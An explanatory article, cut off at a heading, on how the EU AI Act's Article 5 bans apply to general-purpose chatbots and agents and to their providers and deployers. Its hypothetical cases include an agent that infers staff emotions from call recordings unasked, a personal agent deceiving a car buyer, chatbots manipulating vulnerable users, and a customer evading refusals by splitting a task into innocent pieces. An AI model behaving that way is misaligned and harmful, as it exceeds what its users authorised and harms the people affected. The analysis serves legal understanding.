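# How the EU AI Act's prohibited practices apply to highly capable general-purpose AI systems

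## What does Article 5 prohibit?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies across the Union without having to be written into national law.

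The Act imposes stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025, "the 2025 Guidelines") distinguish four levels of risk. At the highest level, Article 5 bans practices that lawmakers found to pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and Union values. High-risk systems are allowed if they meet strict requirements. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the Act does not regulate the rest, which pose minimal or no risk.

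Article 5 originally contained eight bans. In July 2026 the lawmakers amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added two more. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets the new points (ba) and (bb) among the old ones:

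| Point of Article 5(1) | Prohibited practice | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Distorting people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with significant harm as the actual or likely result | 2 February 2025 |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of distortion and harm | 2 February 2025 |
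| (ba) | Generating or manipulating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent | 2 December 2026 |
| (bb) | Generating or manipulating child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence | 2 December 2026 |
| (c) | Scoring people over time by social behaviour or personality, where the score leads to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate bad treatment | 2 February 2025 |
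| (d) | Predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| (e) | Building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | 2 February 2025 |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
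| (h) | Identifying people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, outside three narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |

The dates come from Article 113. The list can grow. Article 112(1) keeps it under review, and the lawmakers said they made the two additions because systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent have spread since 2024.

Nine of the ten bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Point (h) covers only use. A firm can therefore sell live facial recognition software in the Union without breaching point (h), although other parts of the Act will regulate the product. A police force that uses the software in a shopping street could breach point (h).

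The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. Software that reads the emotions of customers in a shop, for instance, falls outside point (f) because customers are neither at work nor in school. A system that falls outside a ban can still be subject to the Act's other rules. The regulator adds that most systems that benefit from an exception in Article 5 will count as high-risk, and that a high-risk system can still be prohibited if someone uses it in a way that meets every condition of a ban.

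### The vocabulary of the bans

Much of Article 5's wording, even in bans that protect human dignity, comes from EU product law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Lawmakers used this wording because they based most of the bans on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives them power to regulate the internal market. Only the restrictions on law-enforcement use of remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction rest on Article 16, which covers data protection.

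The definitions are in Article 3, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. To illustrate them, suppose a company in California trains a large language model and sells a chatbot built on it to customers in Europe under its own brand.

The chatbot is an **AI system** under Article 3(1), which defines one as a machine-based system that is designed to work with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference distinguishes the chatbot from a web form that returns fixed replies.

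The language model underlying the chatbot is a **general-purpose AI model** (Article 3(63)), which means that it displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can become part of many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Since the chatbot runs on that model and can serve a variety of purposes, it is also a **general-purpose AI system** (Article 3(66)). Because this wording refers to what the system can do, merely advertising the chatbot as a recipe helper would not make it a single-purpose product if it would draft a contract just as readily.

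The difference between a model and a system matters because every ban in Article 5 concerns AI systems. The Act regulates general-purpose models as such in a different chapter, which sets different duties.

A **provider** (Article 3(3)) develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. The Californian company is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. A Polish software house that builds a tutoring app on the same model and sells it under its own name is the provider of the app.

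A **deployer** (Article 3(4)) uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. An insurer in Lyon whose claims staff use the chatbot is a deployer. The Californian company is also a deployer if its own recruiters use the chatbot to sift applications.

**Placing on the market** (Article 3(9)) means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" (Article 3(10)) means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment, so a free version of the chatbot counts too. **Putting into service** (Article 3(11)) means supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or for the supplier's own use in the Union, for its intended purpose. This includes systems that are never on general sale, such as a version the company builds only for the Lyon insurer or an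 internal assistant it rolls out to its Dublin office.

The Act does not define **use**, the only act that all ten bans cover. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the 2025 Guidelines read the term broadly, as the use or deployment of a system at any point in its life after it is placed on the market or put into service. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* adds that this includes misuse, whether or not it was reasonably foreseeable. If an insurer uses the chatbot for a banned practice in violation of the company's terms, that still counts as use of an AI system, and the insurer is responsible for it.

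**Intended purpose** (Article 3(12)) is the use for which the provider intends the system, as shown in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, statements and technical documentation. The provider largely controls this definition, but a salesperson's promise to a client counts as well as the written terms. **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** (Article 3(13)) is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The company may describe its chatbot as an aid for writing and research, but it can easily foresee that somebody will ask it for scam letters to pensioners. The reference to other AI systems also covers a second firm's software agent sending the chatbot instructions that no human wrote.

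These definitions settle most, but not all, questions of who is responsible for a breach, because Article 5(1) lists prohibited acts without specifying who commits them. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* noted that the terms "provider" and "deployer" were missing from the article, and interpreted it as binding anyone who places a prohibited system on the market or puts it into service. An importer fits that reading well, since Article 3(6) describes an importer as someone who places a foreign firm's system on the Union market. A distributor fits it less well, because a distributor makes available a system that someone else has already placed on the market. The Omnibus has reduced this uncertainty slightly by adding paragraph 1a, which expressly limits the ban on use in points (ba) and (bb) to deployers, but it left the text of the eight older bans unchanged.

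### Who and what is outside the Act

Being based in California does not exempt the company from the Act. Article 2(1) covers providers who place systems on the Union market, wherever they are based, and providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the system's output in the Union. The exemptions are elsewhere in Article 2, and Pingen (2025) reports in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the Commission reads them narrowly.

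Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that a public or private body markets or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the military exclusion by the special character of defence policy and by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states.

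The word "exclusively" is important for a general-purpose system. If the Californian company supplies its chatbot to a defence ministry only for operational planning, that supply is outside the Act, but the same chatbot is still covered when offered on the open market.

Ordinary policing does not count as national security; if it did, point (h) would have nothing to apply to. According to Tech Policy Press, one of the few clear answers in the 2025 Guidelines is that the Act covers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the Union's police and border agencies. It also reports that human rights groups worry police forces will label their work as national security to avoid the bans, and finds that the Guidelines add nothing to existing case law on this point. The Guidelines therefore give the least guidance on national security, the most consequential exclusion. A smaller exclusion, in Article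 2(4), covers foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI systems in police or judicial cooperation with the Union, if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

One of the Act's two research and development exclusions, Article 2(6), covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's experimental model can qualify, but a commercial chatbot doesn't qualify just because a laboratory subscribes to it, since scientific research was never its sole purpose.

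Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The Californian company may therefore test in its own offices whether an unreleased version of the chatbot can manipulate its testers, without Article 5 applying. Other EU law still applies to such experiments. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems before they reach the market, but the bans in Article 5 still apply to those tests.

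**Personal use.** Article 2(10) exempts individuals who use AI systems in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the Act's obligations for deployers. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to wear down a former partner with manipulative messages is therefore not a deployer under the Act. Criminal law may well apply, and the recitals to the Omnibus expressly preserve prosecution for conduct that the new bans also cover. A freelance translator who works from home is not exempt, because her use is professional.

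The exemption also covers only the user. A company that places a prohibited chatbot on the market breaches Article 5 even if all its customers are private individuals.

**The bans also cover open-source systems.** Article 2(12) generally leaves free and open-source AI systems outside the Act, but the exemption is lost if somebody markets such a system or puts it into service and it is high-risk or comes under Article 5 or Article 50 (transparency). If the Californian company published its chatbot with all its code and parameters for anyone to download, every ban would still apply.

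A hobbyist who posts a system online with no commercial activity behind it can still argue that they have not placed it on the market, because the definition of making a system available requires a "commercial activity". The argument is the same under any licence, but it does not protect a business that later uses the system for a prohibited practice.

### The standing of the 2025 Guidelines

Phrases such as "purposefully manipulative" or "untargeted scraping" are not self-explanatory, so Article 96(1)(b) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how the bans work in practice. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are meant to ensure the "consistent, effective, and uniform application" of the Act across the Union. They provide legal explanations and worked examples.

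The Commission's Guidelines on prohibited practices have two dates. On 4 February 2025, two days after the first bans began to apply, the Commission published the text but approved only the content of a draft. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) postponed formal adoption until all language versions were ready and made the Guidelines applicable only from then. The adopted version is dated 29 July 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the same day for the publication of all language versions, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also places the adoption in July. Commentary from the spring of 2025 therefore discusses the approved draft.

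The Guidelines are not binding, even though the Commission has adopted them. They explain how the Commission interprets Article 5, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A court could therefore rule against a company that followed the Guidelines or in favor of one that did not.

The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, but they carry weight in practice. Article 99(1) obliges member states to take them into account when laying down and enforcing penalties, and the Bundesnetzagentur bases its public explanation of the bans on them. The guidelines are a first attempt, and the Commission may revise them as experience accumulates. They do not cover points (ba) and (bb), because those bans did not exist in July 2025. The European Parliament and Council explain those two bans in recitals 10 to 15 of the Omnibus, including the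 safeguards expected of providers and what makes a depiction "realistic".

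## Can a system without a fixed purpose break a ban on particular practices?

The bans in Article 5 apply to general-purpose AI systems as well as to systems with a single intended purpose, and a provider can breach them without advertising a banned use. The European Commission takes this position in section 2.7 of the 2025 Guidelines, but the wording of Article 5 supports it better for some bans than for others. It is less clear how likely a banned use must be, and how little the provider must have done to prevent it, before selling the system becomes a breach.

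### Why a bare model is outside Article 5

Every ban in Article 5 concerns an AI system, and the Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. Article 2(1)(a), which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its amended form, lists providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and separately lists providers who place general-purpose AI models on the market. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes the same distinction and notes that the Commission's first draft had no rules on general-purpose models, and that the Council and the Parliament proposed them later.

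A company that only publishes a language model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, has placed a model on the market. Chapter V sets the company's duties. Article 5 does not apply to that release, even if the model could write convincing scam letters.

According to recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A chat window is enough, so the Californian company from the earlier examples creates an AI system when it puts its model behind one. The Polish software house creates another by connecting the same model to its tutoring app. Supplying the model does not make the Californian company the app's provider.

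Access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the supplier's servers, is harder to classify as the supply of a model or of a system. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of putting a model on the market. The Commission's 2025 Guidelines list them among the ways of supplying a system, alongside cloud access, downloads and physical copies, and even refer to "an API or other user interface". An API can evidently be used to supply either, and the Act contains no test for telling which.

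Whether an API counts as an AI system or only a model probably depends on what the service includes. If the customer's requests pass through standing instructions, a content filter, a web search tool and a memory of earlier conversations, the supplier has added a good deal to the model. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing on the 2026 reforms by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives language-model APIs and agent platforms as examples of multi-purpose AI systems in its summary of the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk classification. A supplier that tries to avoid Article 5 by calling its API "only a model" is taking a risk.

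Suppose a Californian company supplies an API that a Polish software house uses to build an app. The API could itself count as a general-purpose AI system, because the definition includes systems meant for integration into other systems. If it does, the Californian company has its own responsibilities under Article 5 for what it supplies, and the Polish software house has separate ones for the finished app.

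### What the Commission expects of providers

In section 2.7 of the Guidelines, the Commission states that the prohibitions apply to any AI system, whether it has an intended purpose or can serve many. Each company in the supply chain should take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system.

Under the Commission's central rule, a provider should not place a general-purpose or other system on the market or put it into service if it is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a way that Article 5 bans. The Commission derives this rule from the words "placing on the market" and "putting into service" in the bans.

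The rule applies when a system "behaves" in a prohibited manner, as when a chatbot starts to manipulate its users unprompted, or when it is "directly used" in one, as when an employer instructs a chatbot to judge the mood of staff on video calls. The Commission does not explain "directly" in this passage, but the word must exclude some uses. If a programmer asks a coding assistant for a script that collects photographs of faces from the web, then runs it elsewhere to build a facial recognition database, the assistant has helped with a banned practice, but it is doubtful that anyone directly used it for one. There is much less doubt if the assistant is an agent that runs the script itself and fills the database.

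The Commission gives no percentage for "reasonably likely". It does explain the phrase in its discussion of manipulation, where the words come from Article 5(1)(a) itself and describe the likelihood of significant harm. There the test is objective and relies on accepted technical and scientific criteria. It considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether they took appropriate steps to prevent it. Harm does not count if it comes from outside the system and nobody in their position could foresee or control it. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider knows nothing about.

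If the same approach governs banned uses, a use that is merely possible is not enough. This is hard to apply to very popular systems, because a banned use that occurred in one conversation in a million would be unlikely in any given conversation but practically certain across a service with a hundred million users. The Commission does not say in section 2.7 which of these likelihoods matters. Elsewhere it treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, which favours looking at the whole user base, but that passage concerns how serious the harm is rather than how likely a banned use is.

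The Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable measures" to prevent and reduce prohibited behaviour and misuse. For a general-purpose chatbot that might manipulate people, these include safe and ethical design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, transparency, user control and suitable information in the instructions. The provider should have them in place before putting the chatbot on the market. "Verifiable" presumably means that an outsider can check the measures, so a provider that claims to have trained a chatbot to refuse certain requests should have test results to support the claim.

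Providers need to address only reasonably foreseeable misuse, and their measures must be feasible and proportionate for the particular system and circumstances. The Commission does not define "feasible" or "proportionate", though its reasoning gives some idea of what they mean. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can filter outputs, notice patterns of abuse and close accounts. A company that lets people download the whole system can do much less after release, so it has to rely more on how it designs and trains the system beforehand. Cost and lost usefulness must also be relevant, since the Commission wants providers to balance risks against benefits.

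What a provider can feasibly do also depends on the ban. For points (d) to (h), which the Commission describes as linked to a very specific purpose, providers may have few technical options and may have to rely mainly on instructions and restrictions of use. The Commission's example is a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions. Its provider may be unable to tell whether a customer is using that function in an office, where it is usually banned, or for a medical reason, which is an exception. The provider can exclude the banned use in its terms and explain the rule to customers. If it learns that a customer is breaking the rule, the Commission expects it to act.

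A provider may learn of misuse from a complaint, or from its own checks if the system runs on its platform. The Commission accepts that monitoring may sometimes be appropriate, but says it must not become general surveillance of everything deployers do. It leaves providers to work out how to find unreported banned uses without watching customers in general.

### Who is responsible in three typical cases

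**The provider markets the banned use.** Suppose the Californian company tells employers that its assistant can listen to staff meetings and report who is unhappy. The assistant also has many lawful uses, but sales material helps to determine a system's intended purpose, and here that purpose includes inferring emotions at work. If no exception applies, the company breaches Article 5 when it places the assistant on the market for that use, even if no employer has switched the function on.

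An employer who does use it commits a separate breach as deployer, but one who buys the same assistant to translate invoices does not, because that use does not meet the conditions of any ban.

The Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from the "objective" of distorting behaviour in Article 5(1)(a), and notes that providers usually do not state a manipulative objective in the instructions or sales material. A provider that designs a shopping assistant to push customers into ruinous purchases therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to a brochure about helpful recommendations.

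**The provider forbids the use, but the system readily does it.** The company's terms now prohibit fraud and manipulation. A customer asks the chatbot to talk elderly people into worthless investments, tailoring its approach to each person's fears and loneliness, and the chatbot complies.

The customer is clearly responsible, since misuse in breach of the provider's terms still counts as use.

Whether the provider is also responsible depends on the steps set out above. The provider could foresee fraud against elderly people because it is an obvious misuse of a fluent chatbot. Developers already screen outputs and train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so some safeguards were feasible, and the potential harm is serious enough to justify the expense. If the provider relied on its terms alone, it has most likely failed to do what the Commission expects. It is much less likely to be responsible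 if it built in sensible protections and this customer found a rare gap.

The answer would change if the customer had asked for something that is unlawful only in a particular setting. A film student or a personnel manager might ask a chatbot to describe the mood of a person in a video, so the chatbot's readiness to answer is weak evidence that its provider was careless.

**The deployer bypasses working safeguards.** When the chatbot refuses to write the investment pitches, a third customer spends two weeks splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces until the refusals stop. The Commission expressly expects deployers not to bypass a provider's safety guardrails, so this customer has no excuse. The provider has a good defence if its safeguards were reasonable for the risks it could foresee.

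That defence can weaken over time. Once the trick circulates on a public forum and works for anyone who copies it, the provider can foresee the misuse, and its safeguard no longer works in practice. Lawmakers expressly require providers to take foreseeable circumvention into account for the two bans added in 2026. The older bans contain no such express requirement, but the Commission wants compliance throughout a system's life, with monitoring and updates.

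It is less clear how a provider breaches the older bans by doing nothing after release. "Placing on the market" covers only a system's first release, so a chatbot with adequate protections at that point met the requirement then. A company that later releases a new version may be placing a new system on the market, and a company that uses its own chatbot is also a deployer. Neither argument covers a provider that leaves an old version running and ignores a known weakness. The Commission derives a continuing duty from the Act as a whole, but a court might want a firmer basis in the text before upholding a fine.

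An insurer that builds an assistant for its own claims staff is both the provider and the deployer, and has to meet the expectations for both roles. Its employees are not deployers as long as they work within its procedures and under its control. The insurer also remains the deployer when contractors operate the assistant on its behalf.

Private individuals are usually exempt from the deployer rules because their use of AI is purely personal, but the Commission does not regard criminal activity as purely personal, even when nobody profits from it. Someone who uses a chatbot to run a campaign of manipulative messages against a former partner may therefore count as a deployer if the campaign is a crime. If the conduct is unlawful but not criminal, the exemption still applies, and the conduct has to be dealt with under other laws.

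### What a usage policy achieves

Almost every large provider publishes a policy that lists forbidden uses. The policy helps to show that a banned practice is not part of the system's intended purpose, and it gives the provider a contractual basis for closing an account. The Commission expects providers to have one, along with instructions that explain how to use the system lawfully and what human oversight it needs.

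A usage policy alone, though, does not make the system less likely to do what the policy forbids. The Commission asks providers to exclude prohibited uses by contract in addition to building in safeguards. It treats terms and instructions as the main measure only where the provider can do little else, as with emotion recognition in settings the provider cannot see. A policy may even count against a provider that does nothing more, because a company that has written down a particular misuse can hardly claim that it failed to foresee it.

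A provider's usage policy does not protect a deployer either. An employer cannot justify inferring emotions at work on the grounds that the policy permits it or does not mention it, because a contract cannot authorise what Article 5 forbids.

### Is capability enough?

There are two simpler alternatives to the Commission's reading of Article 5. Under the stricter reading, a provider breaches the article as soon as its system is broadly capable of a banned practice and misuse is foreseeable. Under the more lenient reading, Article 5 bans practices, so it cannot apply to a system merely because of what the system could do.

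Much of the Act's structure favours the stricter reading. Article 5's vocabulary comes from product law, which aims to prevent harm. The Commission accordingly says that providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse before they place a system on the market. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot encourages some users to exercise dangerously, although the provider did not intend this. The Commission concludes that the prohibition applies because the chatbot is capable of distorting users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and the provider has not taken appropriate preventive measures.

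The second half of that sentence rules out the strict reading, because capability was sufficient only when safeguards were missing. The strict reading would also ban far too much. A capable assistant that accepts images and sound can probably guess at emotions, and one that reads documents can rank people by their past behaviour. If capability and foreseeable misuse were enough, hardly any such assistant could lawfully be sold, and the Act's separate definition of a general-purpose AI system would mostly cover illegal products. The Commission assumes that such systems can be lawful, since it advises the provider of one that can read emotions on its terms of use. It also says that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

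*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the lenient reading some support. It concludes that the Act prohibits uses and practices of technology rather than technology itself, but also that practices of general-purpose AI systems may fall under the bans. These conclusions are compatible because Article 5 treats placing a system on the market as one of the practices it can prohibit. Customers have not yet used a system when it first goes on the market, so a ban that applies then must depend on what the system is for or what it is likely to do. If only actual misuse counted, the words "placing on the market" would add almost nothing.

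The individual bans differ, however, in how much room they leave for a provider who has no banned purpose in mind:

| Points of Article 5(1) | Relevant wording | Effect on providers of general-purpose systems |
|---|---|---|
| (a), (b) | The system deploys certain techniques or exploits vulnerabilities, with the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting behaviour | No banned purpose is necessary |
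| (ba), (bb) | The system generates or manipulates certain material | An express safeguards test applies |
| (c) | The system evaluates or classifies people, with the score leading to certain bad treatment | A breach depends heavily on what happens to the score |
| (d) to (g) | Putting into service "for this specific purpose", alongside placing on the market and use | Purpose and context carry more weight |
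| (h) | Use for law enforcement | Selling the system is not a breach |

The case for provider liability is therefore strongest under points (a) and (b), where the Act's own text includes the words "effect" and "reasonably likely". *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) translates parts of Article 5 into a formal logic that software can check, using one predicate to link a system to its purpose and another to link it to its consequences. For a chatbot with no single purpose, the first predicate is hard to fill in, but the second works as it would for any other system.

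For points (c) to (g), the Commission takes a phrase that the Act uses about harm in two bans and applies it to prohibited use in general. This is a sensible way to read a ban on placing a system on the market, but a provider facing a heavy fine would certainly argue that it is only an interpretation in a non-binding document.

The 2026 amendments support arguments on both sides. The European Parliament and Council wrote a safeguards test into the law for points (ba) and (bb), and explained in recital 12 that those bans should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images or video. A provider could argue that if lawmakers had wanted the same test for the older bans, they would have written it there too. An authority could reply that lawmakers described their amendment as bringing clarity, and that they adopted an approach much like the one the Commission was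 already using. The authority's argument seems better for the bans on manipulation and exploitation, whose text already covers unintended effects. For bans tied to a specific purpose, the provider's argument is also a serious one.

A provider risks breaching a ban when a prohibited use or behaviour is reasonably likely, the provider could have foreseen it, and workable safeguards are missing. A system's capability alone is not a breach. It is uncertain how far a court would extend this test to points (c) to (g).

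### When an agent does something nobody asked for

These rules assume that somebody intends a banned use or carries it out. An AI agent, a system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, can choose a method its user never considered.

Suppose the insurer in Lyon runs an agent built on the Californian company's model. A manager asks it to find out why the claims department keeps losing staff. The agent has access to recorded telephone calls. It analyses the employees' voices, infers which of them are angry or dejected, and puts the results in a table. Nobody asked it to do this, but point (f) prohibits inferring employees' emotions from their voices at work.

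The agent itself cannot be the deployer, because Article 3(4) limits that role to people, companies, public authorities and other bodies. The word "agency" in that article means a public body, not software. If anyone is using the system, it is the insurer.

The insurer is arguably the deployer. According to the Commission, having authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is actually used. The insurer chose the agent, set its goal and gave it access to the call recordings. A company is also the deployer when its employees operate a system, even though they make many small decisions that no director sees. If delegating a task to software ended the company's responsibility, a company could easily get around every ban on use by giving its software a vague instruction.

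The comparison with employees is imperfect because the Commission refers to staff who act within the company's procedures and under its control, and the agent's choice may have been outside both. Point (f) also concerns the use of AI systems "to infer emotions", which suggests that somebody intended the inference. The insurer could say that it used an agent to investigate staff turnover and that the agent inferred emotions by accident.

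The strength of that defence varies between bans. It is weak under point (a), because the Commission holds that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, and that the system itself may have a manipulative objective. However, the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The defence succeeds under points (ba) and (bb), because the ban on use covers only deployers who act for the purpose of producing the prohibited material, and recital 12 excludes accidental generation. The wording of point (f) and the other older bans does not specify whether an unrequested act by an agent is a prohibited use by the company that runs it, and neither does section 2.7 of the Guidelines.

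An authority could avoid a harsh result by finding a breach but taking the insurer's lack of intent into account when setting the fine, since Article 99(7) lists the intentional or negligent character of an infringement among the relevant factors. The insurer's position also changes once the manager opens the table. The company has a decent case if it deletes the table and blocks the agent's access to the recordings, but if it keeps the table and plans next year's staffing around it, it has chosen that use itself.

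The provider's responsibility is easier to establish in principle, because the Commission's rule covers systems that are reasonably likely to "behave" in a prohibited manner as well as systems that people misuse. A provider who sells an agent for open-ended office work should expect it to find personal data and try unexpected methods. The provider can test for this, train the agent not to infer employees' emotions, or make it ask for approval before it analyses recordings of people. The insurer decides what data the agent can reach. The Commission wants responsibility to follow such practical control. If a third company has built the agent from somebody else's model, that company is the agent's provider and will often be best placed to exercise this control.

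*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a critique of psychological vocabulary in AI governance, objects to the wording of the Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques. It argues that this wording applies a concept of guilty intent to a statistical system and divides agency between the system, the provider and the deployer. It argues that authorities should instead ask which patterns of output a particular deployment produced and which people configured it.

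The critics' approach is useful for investigating the insurer's agent because it directs attention to access rights, instructions and test records, all of which exist, rather than to what the agent "wanted". The Commission has already moved partly towards this approach. It defines manipulative techniques partly by what they objectively aim to do, and it does not require human intent to cause harm. But it still has to distinguish purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation, so some question of intent remains. The critics' approach also would not settle who pays when two companies each configured part of the system and neither foresaw the result.

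When AI agents act through other agents, attributing a practice to a company takes more steps, but the basis for attribution stays the same. Suppose a broker's agent instructs the insurer's chatbot to pressure a customer, and no human at either company wrote the instruction. The Commission reads "use" broadly, to include integrating a system into more complex systems and processes. The broker may therefore be using the insurer's chatbot through its own agent, while the insurer is still operating the chatbot under its own authority, so both could be deployers. Reasonably foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so the provider of either system can hardly claim that such an exchange was unforeseeable.

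The gap is larger when the user is a private individual. Someone might ask a personal agent to sell an old car, and the agent might, without the user's knowledge, deceive the buyer into a purchase that ruins them. The user acted in a purely personal capacity and probably committed no crime, so there is no deployer to hold responsible under Article 5, only the agent's provider. Whether the provider is in breach depends on whether such behaviour was reasonably likely when the agent went on the market, and on what the provider had done to prevent it.

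## When does a chatbot or agent manipulate or exploit people unlawfully?

A company breaches the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) when it sells or uses an AI system whose underhand techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely to. It breaches the ban on exploitation in Article 5(1)(b) when the system takes advantage of a weakness due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and the same kind of harm results or is reasonably likely to. In the Commission's view, a company can breach either ban unintentionally. Persuasion is lawful in itself, though experiments show that chatbots can be more persuasive than trained people. Most cases will probably depend on whether an authority can show that the chatbot caused significant harm.

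### What an authority has to show

| | Point (a): manipulation | Point (b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have | The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour |
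| Harm | Actual or reasonably likely significant harm to that person, another person or a group | Actual or reasonably likely significant harm to that person or another person |

An authority must establish every condition in the table, plus a plausible causal link from the method to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The European Commission lists four conditions and discusses the causal link separately. The Future of Privacy Forum counts the link as a fifth condition, which makes sense because a case can fail even if only the link is missing.

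The Commission's original proposal for point (a) covered only subliminal techniques. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques and harm to groups. The final text also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that is not their objective.

### Which techniques point (a) covers

**Subliminal techniques** influence people through stimuli they do not consciously notice, such as an image that flashes by too quickly or a voice masked by music. A text-only chatbot has few opportunities to use them, but one that speaks or generates video has more. The Commission also includes two techniques that ordinary interface design can use. One is misdirection, which draws people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. The other alters users' sense of time to make them impatient or dependent.

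**Purposefully manipulative techniques** "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a difficult situation. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages for that person alone.

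**Deceptive techniques** present false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people and undermine their free choice, or that has that effect. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to get money is a clear example.

A chatbot that gets facts wrong is usually not manipulating people unlawfully. The Commission accepts that language models sometimes invent things, and suggests this may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health, education and elections. The last condition is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot, because people ask the same system about recipes, medication and how to vote.

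Telling people that they are talking to a machine helps, but it is not a complete defence, because a chatbot can still deceive them about other things. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine. The Commission says visible disclosure can reduce the risk of deception, but acknowledges that some techniques may distort behaviour despite the notice.

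### Whose vulnerability point (b) protects

Point (b) covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation:

- Age includes everyone under 18, and older people whose cognitive capacity has declined or who struggle with modern technology.
- Disability includes long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments.
- The social and economic category includes people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. It can also include people who are temporarily unemployed, deep in debt or in an insecure migration situation.

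The Commission does not treat loneliness as a vulnerability under point (b), because anybody can be lonely and so it is not a specific social or economic situation. Exploiting loneliness may still breach point (a). The exclusion leaves a considerable gap in point (b) for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

Exploiting a vulnerability means using it in a harmful way. An app that blind people cannot operate does not exploit their disability. A system whose biased training data happens to disadvantage poor people does not automatically exploit their poverty, but it does if the provider knows about unlawful discrimination and the significant harm it is likely to cause, and does nothing. A company cannot avoid the ban by targeting postcodes instead of poverty when the two closely correlate. Targeting people by their model of phone does not count, because the connection to poverty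 is too loose.

A general-purpose chatbot can identify vulnerable people from what they tell it about their homework, their diagnosis or their unpaid rent. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot for the general public detects discontent among users who are migrants and pushes them towards extremist violence. The system exploits their situation once the conversation reveals it, even though the provider has not aimed the product at migrants.

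The bans overlap. The Commission would apply point (a) where a technique works regardless of the person's particular weakness, and point (b) where the system targets one of the protected groups. Under point (b), an authority does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that these groups already have less capacity to make one.

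### How much influence is too much

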